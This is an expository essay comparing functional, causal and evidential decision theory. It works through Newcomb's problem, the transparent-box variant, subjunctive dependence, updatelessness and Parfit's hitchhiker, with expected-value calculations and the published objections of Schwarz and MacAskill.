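# Functional decision theory and counterfactual reasoning after the event has occurred

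## Three decision theories and what each does with an observation

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. According to FDT, if a box was filled by someone who predicted a person's choice, she should choose as though its contents depended on that choice, even if she can already see that it holds a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed the theory in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Much of the resistance to FDT concerns the idea that an agent should act on what would have been true even when she can see the actual situation.

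A decision theory is a rule for working out what an agent should do, given her beliefs and aims. Under all three theories, she should maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adding the products, and choosing the act with the highest total. She will perform only one act, so to assess the others she must use counterfactuals, which are suppositions about how things would be if some actual fact were different. The theories differ on how much else would change with the act, and therefore on which probabilities she should use. In most everyday choices they give the same answer, because the only things that vary with the act are things it causes. They give different answers when someone has predicted the act and done something based on that prediction.

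### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who was right in 99% of earlier cases has put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. By the time the agent chooses, the contents can no longer change.

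An evidential decision theorist chooses the act that gives the best expected outcome once she conditions on having done it and on all she has observed. Conditioning on a piece of information, also known as updating, means revising one's probabilities by removing the possibilities that the information rules out. If she conditions on one-boxing, box B is 99% likely to be full; if she conditions on two-boxing, it is 1% likely to be full. The expected values are:

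- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box.

A causal decision theorist chooses the act whose causal effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Her choice cannot cause the box to have been full, so she gives that possibility the same probability, *p*, whichever act she considers. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes.

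A functional decision theorist chooses the output of her decision procedure that would be best if every process that computes or predicts that procedure gave the matching result. She treats her deliberation as computing a fixed function and asks what would follow if that function returned "one box" or "two boxes". If it returned "one box", the predictor would very probably have foreseen this and filled box B, and if it returned "two boxes", the predictor would very probably have left box B empty. The expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box. Her figures match the evidential theorist's, but she reaches them without treating her act merely as evidence about what is in the box.

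In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) notes that philosophers have debated which answer is right for fifty-seven years without reaching a consensus, and he sides with CDT. He argues that it is rational to take both boxes against the kind of predictor that could exist today, which would rely on statistics about how different kinds of people choose. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness (roughly, that the right pattern of processing is enough for a mind), the simulation would itself be conscious, and the agent could not tell whether she was the simulation or the original. Her choice might then cause the predictor to fill the box, so CDT would also favour taking one box. His argument therefore supports one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor without a new decision theory, but only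 for an agent who takes seriously that she may be the simulation. An FDT agent does not need to consider that possibility, because she has reason enough to take one box if the forecast tracks the function she computes.

### Subjunctive dependence

"Tracks" here refers to subjunctive dependence, the central technical idea of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares use this term for the relation between two physical systems that compute the same function. Both systems depend on that function, so if one's output were different, the other's would be too. Suppose that two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one of them can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 as well, although no signal passes between them. The calculators need not share a history either. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still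 give the same answer.

Subjunctive dependence is broader than causation and narrower than correlation. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, what she writes depends causally on the display. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a special case of subjunctive dependence, since she would have written something different if the display had been different. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours match but neither depends on the other. The Tokyo calculator would still have been pink if the Paris one had been green.

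In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent corresponds to the second calculator. An imperfect model weakens the dependence, as a faulty calculator would, but does not remove it. The agent holds only that it makes no sense to imagine her function giving one answer today when a competent forecast of the same function gave another yesterday. This does not require a signal to travel back in time.

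*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a variant in which the relation does not hold. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, that the agent has blue eyes, and that she knows the predictor looks only at eye colour. The forecast is as accurate as before, but it does not depend on what her procedure outputs, so under FDT she takes both boxes. Neal's realistic predictors, who sort people into categories and count how each category has chosen, are much more like this predictor than like a second calculator, so a functional decision theorist could well agree with him about them.

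The same distinction separates FDT from EDT in the older smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Evidential theorists refrain from smoking because it would be evidence that they have the lesion. Causal and functional theorists smoke because whether they get cancer does not depend on their decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused, since it requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires, and they include it mainly for its historical importance.

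Subjunctive dependence raises counterpossible questions, which are counterfactuals whose suppositions are logically or mathematically impossible. A function that returns "one box" on a given input must do so, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336, so asking what would happen if it returned "two boxes" supposes something impossible. Nobody yet has a satisfactory general theory of such questions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason all the time about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictions, and that an FDT agent needs only a narrow range of such suppositions, about how predictions of her would differ.

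They also use the calculators against the best-known argument for two-boxing, which is that both boxes together contain $1,000 more than box B alone, whatever box B holds. That comparison varies the agent's physical act while keeping fixed the output of the function that produces it. They liken this to imagining that a well-functioning calculator displays 3159 while the sum remains 7336. They argue that whether one act "dominates" another depends on how the counterfactuals are built, so the argument restates CDT and gives it no independent support. A comparison built on FDT's counterfactuals is no more neutral, so they rest their case on how much money the agents tend to make.

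### The three rules in symbols

Yudkowsky and Soares write the theories as three formulas of the same shape, which they number 2, 3 and 4:

(2) EDT(*P*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E( *V* | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a* )

(3) CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E( *V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x* )

(4) FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E( *V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*) )

Here *a* stands for an available act and *x* for what the agent has observed. *P* is her probability distribution over the ways the world might be, *V* is the value of the outcome to her, and E is the expectation of that value according to *P*. "Argmax over *a*" means the act that makes the expression after it largest. ACT and OBS are the variables in her model that represent what she does and what she observes. The vertical bar means "given".

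Under formula 2, she chooses the act with the highest expected value given that she observed *x* and performed that act. The formula excludes any act to which she assigns probability zero, because she cannot condition on it.

Formula 3 adds a graph, *G*, whose arrows show what causes what, and an operation called "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To compute do(ACT = one box), the causal theorist sets the act to "one box", follows the arrows outward from it, and recomputes every variable they reach. The other variables keep their old values. In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to box B, so *p* stayed the same in her sum.

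Formula 4 still uses an intervention, but the agent now intervenes on a variable that represents the output of her decision procedure for the input she has received. The graph now shows logical as well as causal dependence, with arrows from that variable to both her act and the prediction. Levinstein and Soares summarize the change as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." On the left side of the formula, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the act that the rule returns. Inside the brackets on the right, it is the name of a variable in the agent's model, which she can reason about without knowing its value. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a model can contain an accurate description of itself in this way.

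### Where the observation goes

Formulas 2 and 3 both condition on OBS = *x*, so every world the agent considers agrees with what she has seen. In Formula 4, the observation appears only in the name of the variable on which she intervenes, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*). If the agent sees *y* instead, the causal theorist conditions on *y*, while the functional theorist intervenes on FDT(*P*, *G*, *y*). The functional theorist still responds to evidence, since she may output different acts for different inputs. But *P* remains the distribution she had before the observation, so she may consider worlds in which she would have observed something else.

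Even in ordinary Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent who understands herself leaves the $1,000 although she is about 99% sure that box B is full. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she does this because when she considers taking both boxes, she supposes that her procedure has a different output, and in that world box B is probably empty. If box B is transparent and she sees that it is full, she becomes certain, but she still compares a world where her procedure leaves the $1,000 and she finds a full box with one where it takes the $1,000 and she most likely finds an empty one.

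The FDT agent still believes what she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an agent's beliefs from the hypothetical worlds she constructs in order to choose, which they compare to notes on scratch paper. She believes the box is full and considers an empty box only as one of these hypotheticals. This answers the charge that she believes a contradiction, but it doesn't explain why a world she knows she isn't in should affect her choice now. The rest of the dispute is largely about that question.

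The usual answer appeals to policies, which are rules that assign an act to each observation the agent might receive. She can evaluate a policy from the prior standpoint, using the probabilities she had before the observation, or from the later standpoint, which includes the observation. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent who selects the best policy can always imitate one who conditions on what she sees, because "condition on everything" is one of the policies, while the reverse does not hold. Selecting a policy can therefore never do worse than conditioning when judged from the prior standpoint. This does not follow for the later standpoint, from which the best policy may call for an act that visibly costs money.

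FDT thus departs from CDT in two ways, which MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. First, FDT uses a wider, logical notion of dependence. Second, it has what they call updatelessness, meaning that the agent chooses a decision rule and does not condition on her observation. Combining the options gives six theories, which they compare on three problems. The third is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who runs the same source code. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

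| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with box B visibly full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| EDT without updating | one box | one box | cooperate |
| CDT without updating | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

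When the agent can see that the box is full, whether she takes the $1,000 depends only on whether she updates on that observation. Even a causal theorist leaves the $1,000 if she chooses a whole decision rule and ignores what she has seen, because the rule she follows is an ordinary cause of the prediction. A functional theorist who updates takes the $1,000. Accepting the calculator example as a reason to one-box in the ordinary problem therefore doesn't commit someone to acting against what they can see, which requires a separate argument for not updating.

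### Lineage, and the difference from updateless decision theory

FDT has several precursors. Soares and Fallenstein trace the selection of whole policies to a 1994 article by the philosopher David Gauthier. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging, a problem about a coin that has already landed, on 19 March 2009, and Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009. Dai's post became the founding text of updateless decision theory (UDT), although it did not yet use the name. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) had the agent intervene on the logical output of her algorithm, an idea that Wolfgang Spohn reached independently in a 2012 paper. The 2017 paper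 on FDT combined that intervention with Dai's proposal not to update on observations, in a notation close to CDT's.

Under UDT the agent chooses the policy that looks best from a standpoint before the observation, then does what it says for the observation received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule in symbols. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

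EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over the ways *E* that things could go, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the weight that *E* receives on the supposition that the algorithm implements *f*, and *U*(*E*) is its value. It finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest total and, on receiving input *X*, returns *f*\*(*X*). The input has no role until the maximising is over. In formula 4, by contrast, the input selects the variable and the agent maximises over single acts for that input.

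Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, and that they wrote the paper in terms of acts because the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. A participant in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a thread on LessWrong, disputes this. Another describes a case in which someone wakes in a red or blue room and must press button A or button B, while a predictor forecasts what she would press in a room of the other colour. She gets $100 if her button differs from the predicted one. The policy "A in red, B in blue" wins against an accurate predictor. An agent who picks only an act for the colour she sees can't be sure of winning, because the better button in each room depends on what she would press in the other. Whether this refutes the footnote depends partly on whether a predictor counts as a second agent.

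Soares also says in the thread that Dai does not endorse FDT's graphs for counterpossible reasoning and hopes for an approach closer to evidential conditioning, under uncertainty about logic itself. MacDermott and colleagues find the two theories hard to compare because neither has a complete formal definition, though they think the intended notions of dependence coincide. On policies, Soares replies that much of what he once credited to choosing a policy comes instead from not updating on one's observations. The case of the visible full box supports this, because formula 4 chooses only an act and still makes the agent leave the $1,000.

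## Two visible boxes, one of them full

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. Box A holds $1,000, as before. Yudkowsky and Soares specify that the predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full. She can take both and leave with $1,001,000, or take only box B and leave with $1,000,000.

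Causal and evidential theorists take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think this is the rational choice. A functional theorist takes only box B.

The words "on seeing both boxes full" keep the problem consistent. Suppose instead that the predictor forecast only whether the agent would take one box or two, and filled box B if the forecast was one. An agent could then follow the rule "take both boxes if box B is full, and only box B if it is empty". If the predictor expects the agent to take one box, she fills box B and the agent takes both. If the predictor expects the agent to take two, she leaves box B empty and the agent takes one. Every forecast about this agent is false, so no predictor could be right about the agent 99% of the time.

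MacDermott and colleagues trace the trouble to a circle in which the forecast depends on the agent's choice, which in turn depends on the visible result of the forecast. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids the circle by barring agents from following rules that create it. MacDermott and colleagues instead make the forecast depend on the agent's rule rather than her choice. The version in the FDT paper does this too, because the predictor considers only how the agent would respond to one particular observation.

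### The calculation

The functional theorist compares two outputs that her procedure might return for the input "both boxes full". In her model, changing this output would change the forecast. The probability that the predictor is right stays at 0.99 whichever output she considers. Because the predictor may be wrong, she also needs to consider how she would respond to an empty box. Let *q* be the probability that she takes both boxes when box B is empty.

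Suppose that her procedure returns "leave the $1,000":

- With probability 0.99, the predictor foresees this and fills box B. The agent sees it full, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000. This contributes 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- With probability 0.01, the predictor errs and leaves box B empty. The agent now has a different input, so the output under consideration doesn't apply. She gets $1,000 if she takes both boxes and nothing if she takes only box B. This contributes 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $10*q*.

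The total is $990,000 + $10*q*.

Now suppose that it returns "take both boxes":

- With probability 0.99, the predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. This contributes 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $990*q*.
- With probability 0.01, the predictor errs and fills box B. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. This contributes 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010.

The total is $10,010 + $990*q*.

Leaving the $1,000 is better by at least $979,010 whatever *q* is, so the agent can decide what to do with a full box before she has decided what to do with an empty one. Still, *q* should be 1. The forecast concerns only her response to a full box, so nothing she would do with an empty box can affect it. When box B is empty, taking both boxes gives her $1,000 and taking box B alone gives her nothing. Setting *q* to 1 or 0 in the two totals gives the value of each of the four rules she might follow:

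| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| take only box B | take both boxes | $990,010 |
| take only box B | take only box B | $990,000 |
| take both boxes | take both boxes | $11,000 |
| take both boxes | take only box B | $10,010 |

MacDermott and colleagues give the same expected payoff, $990,010, for a causal or evidential decision theorist who has committed in advance to leaving the $1,000 if box B is full. Without that commitment, she can expect $11,000.

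Out of 1,000 agents who would leave the $1,000, about 990 find box B full and get $1,000,000 each, while the other ten find it empty and take the $1,000. Out of 1,000 who would take both boxes, about ten find box B full and get $1,001,000 each, while the other 990 get $1,000 each. The agents who would leave the $1,000 are far richer as a group. But among agents who find box B full, those who take both boxes each get $1,000 more than those who don't. The two sides disagree about which comparison measures success.

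### Conditioning on the full box

In the hypothetical where her procedure returns "take both boxes", the agent gives 99% of the probability to cases in which box B is empty. She can see that she is in none of those cases. Suppose she makes the same intervention on her output but then conditions on what she sees. In each hypothetical, she drops the cases with an empty box and divides what remains by the probability of a full one:

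- leave the $1,000: $990,000 ÷ 0.99 = $1,000,000
- take both boxes: $10,010 ÷ 0.01 = $1,001,000

Taking both boxes is now better by $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 was better in the original calculation only because it made a full box much more likely, and dividing by the probability of a full box cancels that advantage. Choosing a policy instead of a single act does not restore it because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, an agent who selects a policy while still conditioning on her observation will take both boxes.

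The FDT paper is inconsistent about whether to condition on seeing the full box. Just before their sum, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent maximises the expectation of *V* given both do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *full*) = *a*) and OBS = *full*. Taken literally, this favours taking both boxes, the opposite of the verdict they defend. But formula 4 has no such condition, and their sum includes the cases in which box B is empty, so the added "OBS = *full*" looks like a slip.

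If the predictor cannot err, the calculation that conditions on seeing a full box breaks down. If the agent's procedure returns "take both boxes", a full box has probability zero, so conditioning on it would require dividing by zero. The calculation without conditioning still works, and gives $1,000,000 for leaving the $1,000 behind, compared with $1,000 for taking both boxes.

An agent could also learn from the full box without holding its contents fixed. Suppose she begins almost certain that she would leave the $1,000. When she sees a full box, she concludes that the predictor was almost certainly right about her. She then intervenes on her output and recomputes everything downstream, keeping her new confidence in the predictor. If she took both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left box B empty, so leaving the $1,000 still looks better. She would favour taking both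 only if she also required box B to be full in both hypotheticals. Learning from the box without fixing its contents is not FDT, however, and the result depends awkwardly on what the agent first believed about herself. An agent who began almost certain that she would take both boxes would conclude from a full box that the predictor had erred, and the same steps would then favour taking both.

### Supposing that a full box is empty

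The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He complains that the agent knows there is a million in the box because she can see it, but FDT treats this as irrelevant. William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. The agent's reasoning can also look incoherent, since she believes the box is full but bases her choice on the thought that it would probably be empty.

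Yudkowsky and Soares hold that hypotheticals are tools for comparing acts rather than beliefs the agent holds. If they are right, the charge of incoherence fails. All deliberation works somewhat like this. A driver who is certain that she will stop at a red light can still work out what would happen if she drove on, without believing both that she will stop and that she won't.

In a comment under his post in November 2022, Schwarz accepted that we can evaluate counterfactuals even when we know that what they suppose is false. But he thinks it "crazy" to judge an act only by its consequences in a situation the agent is sure she is not in. His objection is therefore about relevance, and calling hypotheticals instruments does not answer it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent constructs these hypotheticals from her beliefs, but she does not use her belief that box B is full. A causal theorist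 also supposes things she knows to be false, but only about her own act and what it would cause, so she leaves the contents of the box as she sees them.

Schwarz also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the supposition that the agent takes both boxes with the supposition that FDT recommends taking both. If someone standing in front of a full box took both, then on the natural reading she would get $1,001,000. If FDT recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left box B empty. Both statements can be true because they start from different suppositions. He grants that the first supposition also has a "backtracking" reading, on which one asks what would have had to be different earlier for the person to act that way. On that reading, if the predictor is very reliable, someone might say that the box would have been empty. He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to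 drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act, and to define an act's value solely by what would happen if FDT recommended it. The agent could then admit that she would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes, but she would still need a reason to choose by what would happen if FDT recommended the act.

An example in the comments on Schwarz's post makes this problem easier to see because it involves less money and no boxes. In Schwarz's restatement, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks him on Friday to return $9. She convinces him that before paying him she had worked out what FDT would recommend he do on Friday. If it had recommended keeping the $9, she would have given him only $10. Fred has the $20 in his wallet and can keep all of it. If Alice's forecast was accurate, a functional theorist in his position compares the $11 he has left if FDT recommends returning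 the money with the $10 he would have received if it recommended keeping it, so he returns the $9. The commenter who devised the example asks whether Fred is supposed to hallucinate a different sum in his wallet while he evaluates keeping the money. He need not, for the reason Yudkowsky and Soares give about instruments. But the example shows that FDT's verdict does not depend on the large prize in Newcomb's problem, and Fred's reason to pay is harder to feel when following FDT gains him only a dollar in the comparison.

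### Supposing what cannot happen

The supposition about the agent's procedure raises a separate difficulty, because it is a counterpossible. Schwarz points out that mathematicians often suppose impossible things, such as a largest prime number, to derive a contradiction. But they accept whatever follows from such a supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, it would be true both that box B would be empty if FDT recommended taking both boxes and that it would contain a million, so the agent would have no basis for choosing.

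Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this result by using the graph in formula 4 to specify what changes with the output. They admit that nobody has a general method for deriving such a graph from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. This gap matters little in the transparent problem, because the problem's description specifies that the forecast tracks the agent's response to a full box.

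Schwarz also asks which of the procedure's other outputs the agent should hold fixed when she supposes that one output is different. The calculation above used the same *q* in both totals, which means the agent's response to an empty box was assumed not to change if her response to a full one did. The verdict doesn't depend on this assumption, because even if *q* varied with the output, leaving the $1,000 would be worth at least $990,000 and taking both boxes at most $11,000.

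Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid impossible suppositions by supposing that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes in this situation, since such agents are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, on which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They argue that this does not help, because the predictor forecast the output of the function she actually uses. For the forecast to match her act, she would have to imagine that function behaving as if it were another one, which is also impossible.

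Their argument depends on holding fixed which function the predictor examined. Schwarz objects that they also hold fixed, in every supposition, the agent's knowledge that she follows FDT, without explaining why. If she had been a different kind of person, the predictor would have studied a different kind of person and, for ordinary causal reasons, made a different forecast. A causal theorist who chooses a decision rule without updating on what she sees leaves the $1,000 for the same kind of reason. Both she and Schwarz's imagined agent can reach FDT's verdict without an impossible supposition. But they would still give up $1,000 because of an empty box, even though they can see that no box is empty, so removing the impossible supposition would not satisfy someone who objects to ignoring the observation.

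Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT is no better off. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, so an agent can perform only one act. A causal theorist still imagines performing others, just as a functional theorist imagines different outputs from a function that can have only one. They conclude that any principled objection to saying that an agent controls her function's output would also show that a causal theorist in a deterministic world does not control her act. If the predictor is perfect, a causal theorist who considers both acts must also imagine the predictor being wrong about one of them.

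Schwarz replies that ordinary CDT does not involve supposing anything impossible. He says that when a causal theorist considers taking one box, she imagines that her decision function returns "one box" too, rather than holding its output fixed. In his view, the versions developed by David Lewis, James Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly do not require impossible suppositions, and Judea Pearl's probably does not either. It is also possible for the predictor to err in the usual version of the problem, where the predictor is only very reliable.

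His reply seems right about logic, but determinism remains a difficulty for CDT. An act that the agent does not perform is logically possible, but it is incompatible with the combination of the actual past and the actual laws, so a causal theorist has to choose whether to imagine a different past or different laws. Adam Elga argues that this creates a dilemma for CDT. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends the theory by examining how the laws of nature act as predictors and by challenging an assumption in Elga's proof about how a causal theorist must reason. Whoever is right, the comparison with determinism shows at most that both theories use suppositions that cannot come true. It does not explain why the agent should set aside the contents of a box she can see, which a causal theorist never does.

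### Two versions of dominance

An act dominates another if, with the rest of the world held constant, it is sometimes better and never worse. Nozick originally presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between avoiding dominated acts and maximising expected utility. The two sides disagree about what "the rest of the world" includes. In the transparent problem, sorting the same four outcomes in two ways shows this disagreement. The table assumes that the agent takes both boxes whenever box B is empty.

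| Response to a full box | Box B is full | Box B is empty | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If one sorts the outcomes by what is in box B, taking both boxes dominates, because it is better by $1,000 when the box is full and makes no difference when it is empty. Neither response dominates if one sorts the outcomes by whether the predictor is right, because leaving the $1,000 is better by $999,000 when she is right and worse by $1,000,000 when she is wrong.

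Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the standard requirement that, in tables of this kind, the states in the columns must be independent of the acts in the rows. Without it, a student could argue that she will either pass or fail her exam, that in either case she would rather have spent the evening with friends, and that she should therefore not study. The argument fails because whether she passes depends on whether she studies.

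Causal and functional theorists can both accept this requirement, but they mean different things by "independent". A causal theorist may use the contents of box B as states because they do not depend causally on the agent's choice. A functional theorist may not, because in her model the contents depend on her procedure's output. She can use the predictor's accuracy instead, since she assigns it the same probability whichever output she considers. A causal theorist cannot use the predictor's accuracy, because once box B is full, taking both boxes would make the predictor wrong.

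In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of dominance for FDT, one act dominates another if, with all the relevant subjunctive dependencies held constant, switching the procedure's output from the second to the first is sometimes better and never worse. They claim that FDT agents never choose an act that is dominated in this sense. With a perfect predictor, the table supports their preference for leaving the $1,000, because the last column disappears and $1,000,000 is better than $1,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, leaving the $1,000 is worse in the cases where she errs, so it has the higher average payoff but does not dominate in the usual sense.

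Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that dominance depends on how the counterfactuals are built. To support this, they describe an evidential version, on which one act dominates another if its expected value conditional on performing it is higher. By that standard, refusing to smoke dominates smoking in the smoking lesion problem. They also claim to have found a case in which the best act is causally dominated, but a causal theorist will deny that a causally dominated act can be best.

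Because box B is visible, however, opponents of FDT have an argument that does not rely on causal dominance. Once the agent conditions on seeing that box B is full, she can drop the column in which it is empty and compare only $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. An evidential theorist rejects the causal theorist's dominance argument when box B is opaque, because she thinks her choice is evidence about its contents. When she can already see the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she takes both boxes, as the causal theorist does.

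## Paying the driver after the rescue

Some philosophers who would take both visible boxes think the agent should give up the $1,000 in a problem with the same structure. In Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once she arrives, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For her, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she has reached the city?

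A causal theorist keeps her money because paying cannot bring about a rescue that has already happened. An evidential theorist also keeps hers, because she already knows she is in the city, and learning that she had paid would tell her only that she was $1,000 poorer. If either of them foresees this, she cannot honestly tell the driver that she will pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind.

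A functional theorist pays. She compares two outputs her procedure might return for the input "I am in the city". Counting survival without paying as zero, the expected values are:

- pay: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
- refuse: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem precisely equivalent to the one with two visible boxes. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome in the desert confirms this, because it gives the payoffs of an agent who takes both boxes whenever box B is empty:

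| In the desert | Payoff after adding $1,001,000 | With the visible boxes |
|---|---|---|
| the driver rescues her and she pays | $1,000,000 | box B is full and she leaves the $1,000 |
| the driver rescues her and she refuses | $1,001,000 | box B is full and she takes both boxes |
| the driver leaves her | $1,000 | box B is empty and she takes both boxes |

Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which act is best under any of the three theories.

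The driver needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss at spotting liars. If she is right with probability *r* whatever the agent would do, paying has the higher expected value under FDT whenever *r* is above about 0.5003. The threshold is this low because the agent's life is worth a thousand times the fare.

The predictor models what the agent would do, whereas the driver only judges whether she is lying. Someone who sincerely expected to pay, and then changed her mind at the cash machine, would pass the driver's test. The two cases are therefore equivalent only if the agent can foresee her own choice. If she can, the output of her decision procedure shapes what she expects to do, and that determines whether the promise she makes to the driver is honest.

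### Why someone might pay and still take both boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares offer two explanations for why people respond differently to the two problems. The first is framing, since one story makes the money in the boxes vivid and the other makes death in the desert vivid. The second is that the hitchhiker story has moral overtones, since an agent who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. She has also agreed to pay, and many people think an agreement binds them even when nobody can enforce it. The agent makes no promise to the predictor and owes it nothing for filling a box.

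They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That weakens the intuition in favour of paying as much as the one in favour of taking both boxes. If people would pay out of gratitude or to keep a promise, the hitchhiker case doesn't support FDT, because a causal theorist who valued showing gratitude or keeping her word at more than $1,000 would pay too.

The paper excludes this possibility, since its dollar figures stand for everything the agent cares about. The $1,000 is her net loss from paying, after counting any satisfaction she takes in repaying the driver. That is hard to keep in mind while picturing the scene. A fairer test would remove the debt. Suppose a machine scans the agent's face, rescues her if it predicts that she will burn $1,000 on arrival, and gains nothing when she does. A reader who would still burn the money has an intuition that supports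 FDT. If the reader would now keep it, she was probably responding to the debt to the driver in the original case.

### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares also give arguments for paying the $1,000 that do not rely on intuitions about the driver. The first concerns precommitment, a binding step that an agent takes before an event to fix what she will do after it. In the desert, this might be a contract that takes the fare from her account when she arrives. A causal theorist would gladly sign one before the driver decided, because signing would cause the driver to trust her. On the figures above, the theorist would pay up to $979,010 for the chance to sign.

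They then claim that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had precommitted. Precommitments require foresight and may cost money, and someone stranded without warning may have no way to make one. Someone who follows functional decision theory gets the same benefit without a contract, because the driver can tell that she will pay.

They also use precommitment to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem, following an argument in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. A causal theorist would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the predictor made a forecast, because this would make a full box much more likely. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even before the cancer spread, because that would do nothing for her health. So even by her own standards, a predictor differs from a lesion in an important way,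 and the driver is like the predictor in this respect.

A causal theorist can accept all this and still refuse to pay in the city. Signing the contract would have caused the rescue, but paying now causes only a loss. She can wish she had signed without having any reason to act as if she had. Most agents with reason to regret not signing were left in the desert. A causal theorist who reaches the city without a contract has been lucky, because the driver misjudged her and she now has both her life and her $1,000.

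Yudkowsky and Soares think this reply exposes a defect in CDT. Citing work by Frank Arntzenius, they point out that under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT in future problems of this kind but keep using it in any already under way. A causal theorist who followed that advice on reaching the city would refuse to pay this driver but pay the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess, in a 2004 paper, and James Joyce, in conversation in 2015, accepted this inconsistency over time as rational. They themselves would rather reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of rational action endorses, and CDT does not endorse its own continued use.

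Yudkowsky and Soares's discussion of unfair problems suggests that this standard needs a limit. They imagine a predictor who rewards people for following the rule "choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet" and punishes everyone else. With enough notice, a causal theorist would want to commit herself to that rule, but this hardly shows that alphabetical order is a good guide to action. They answer that it is unfair to reward or punish agents for how they decide, but fair to do so for what they are predicted to do. The driver passes this test because she cares only whether the agent will pay. But excluding alphabetical predictors does not tell the causal theorist why she should pay for a rescue that has already happened.

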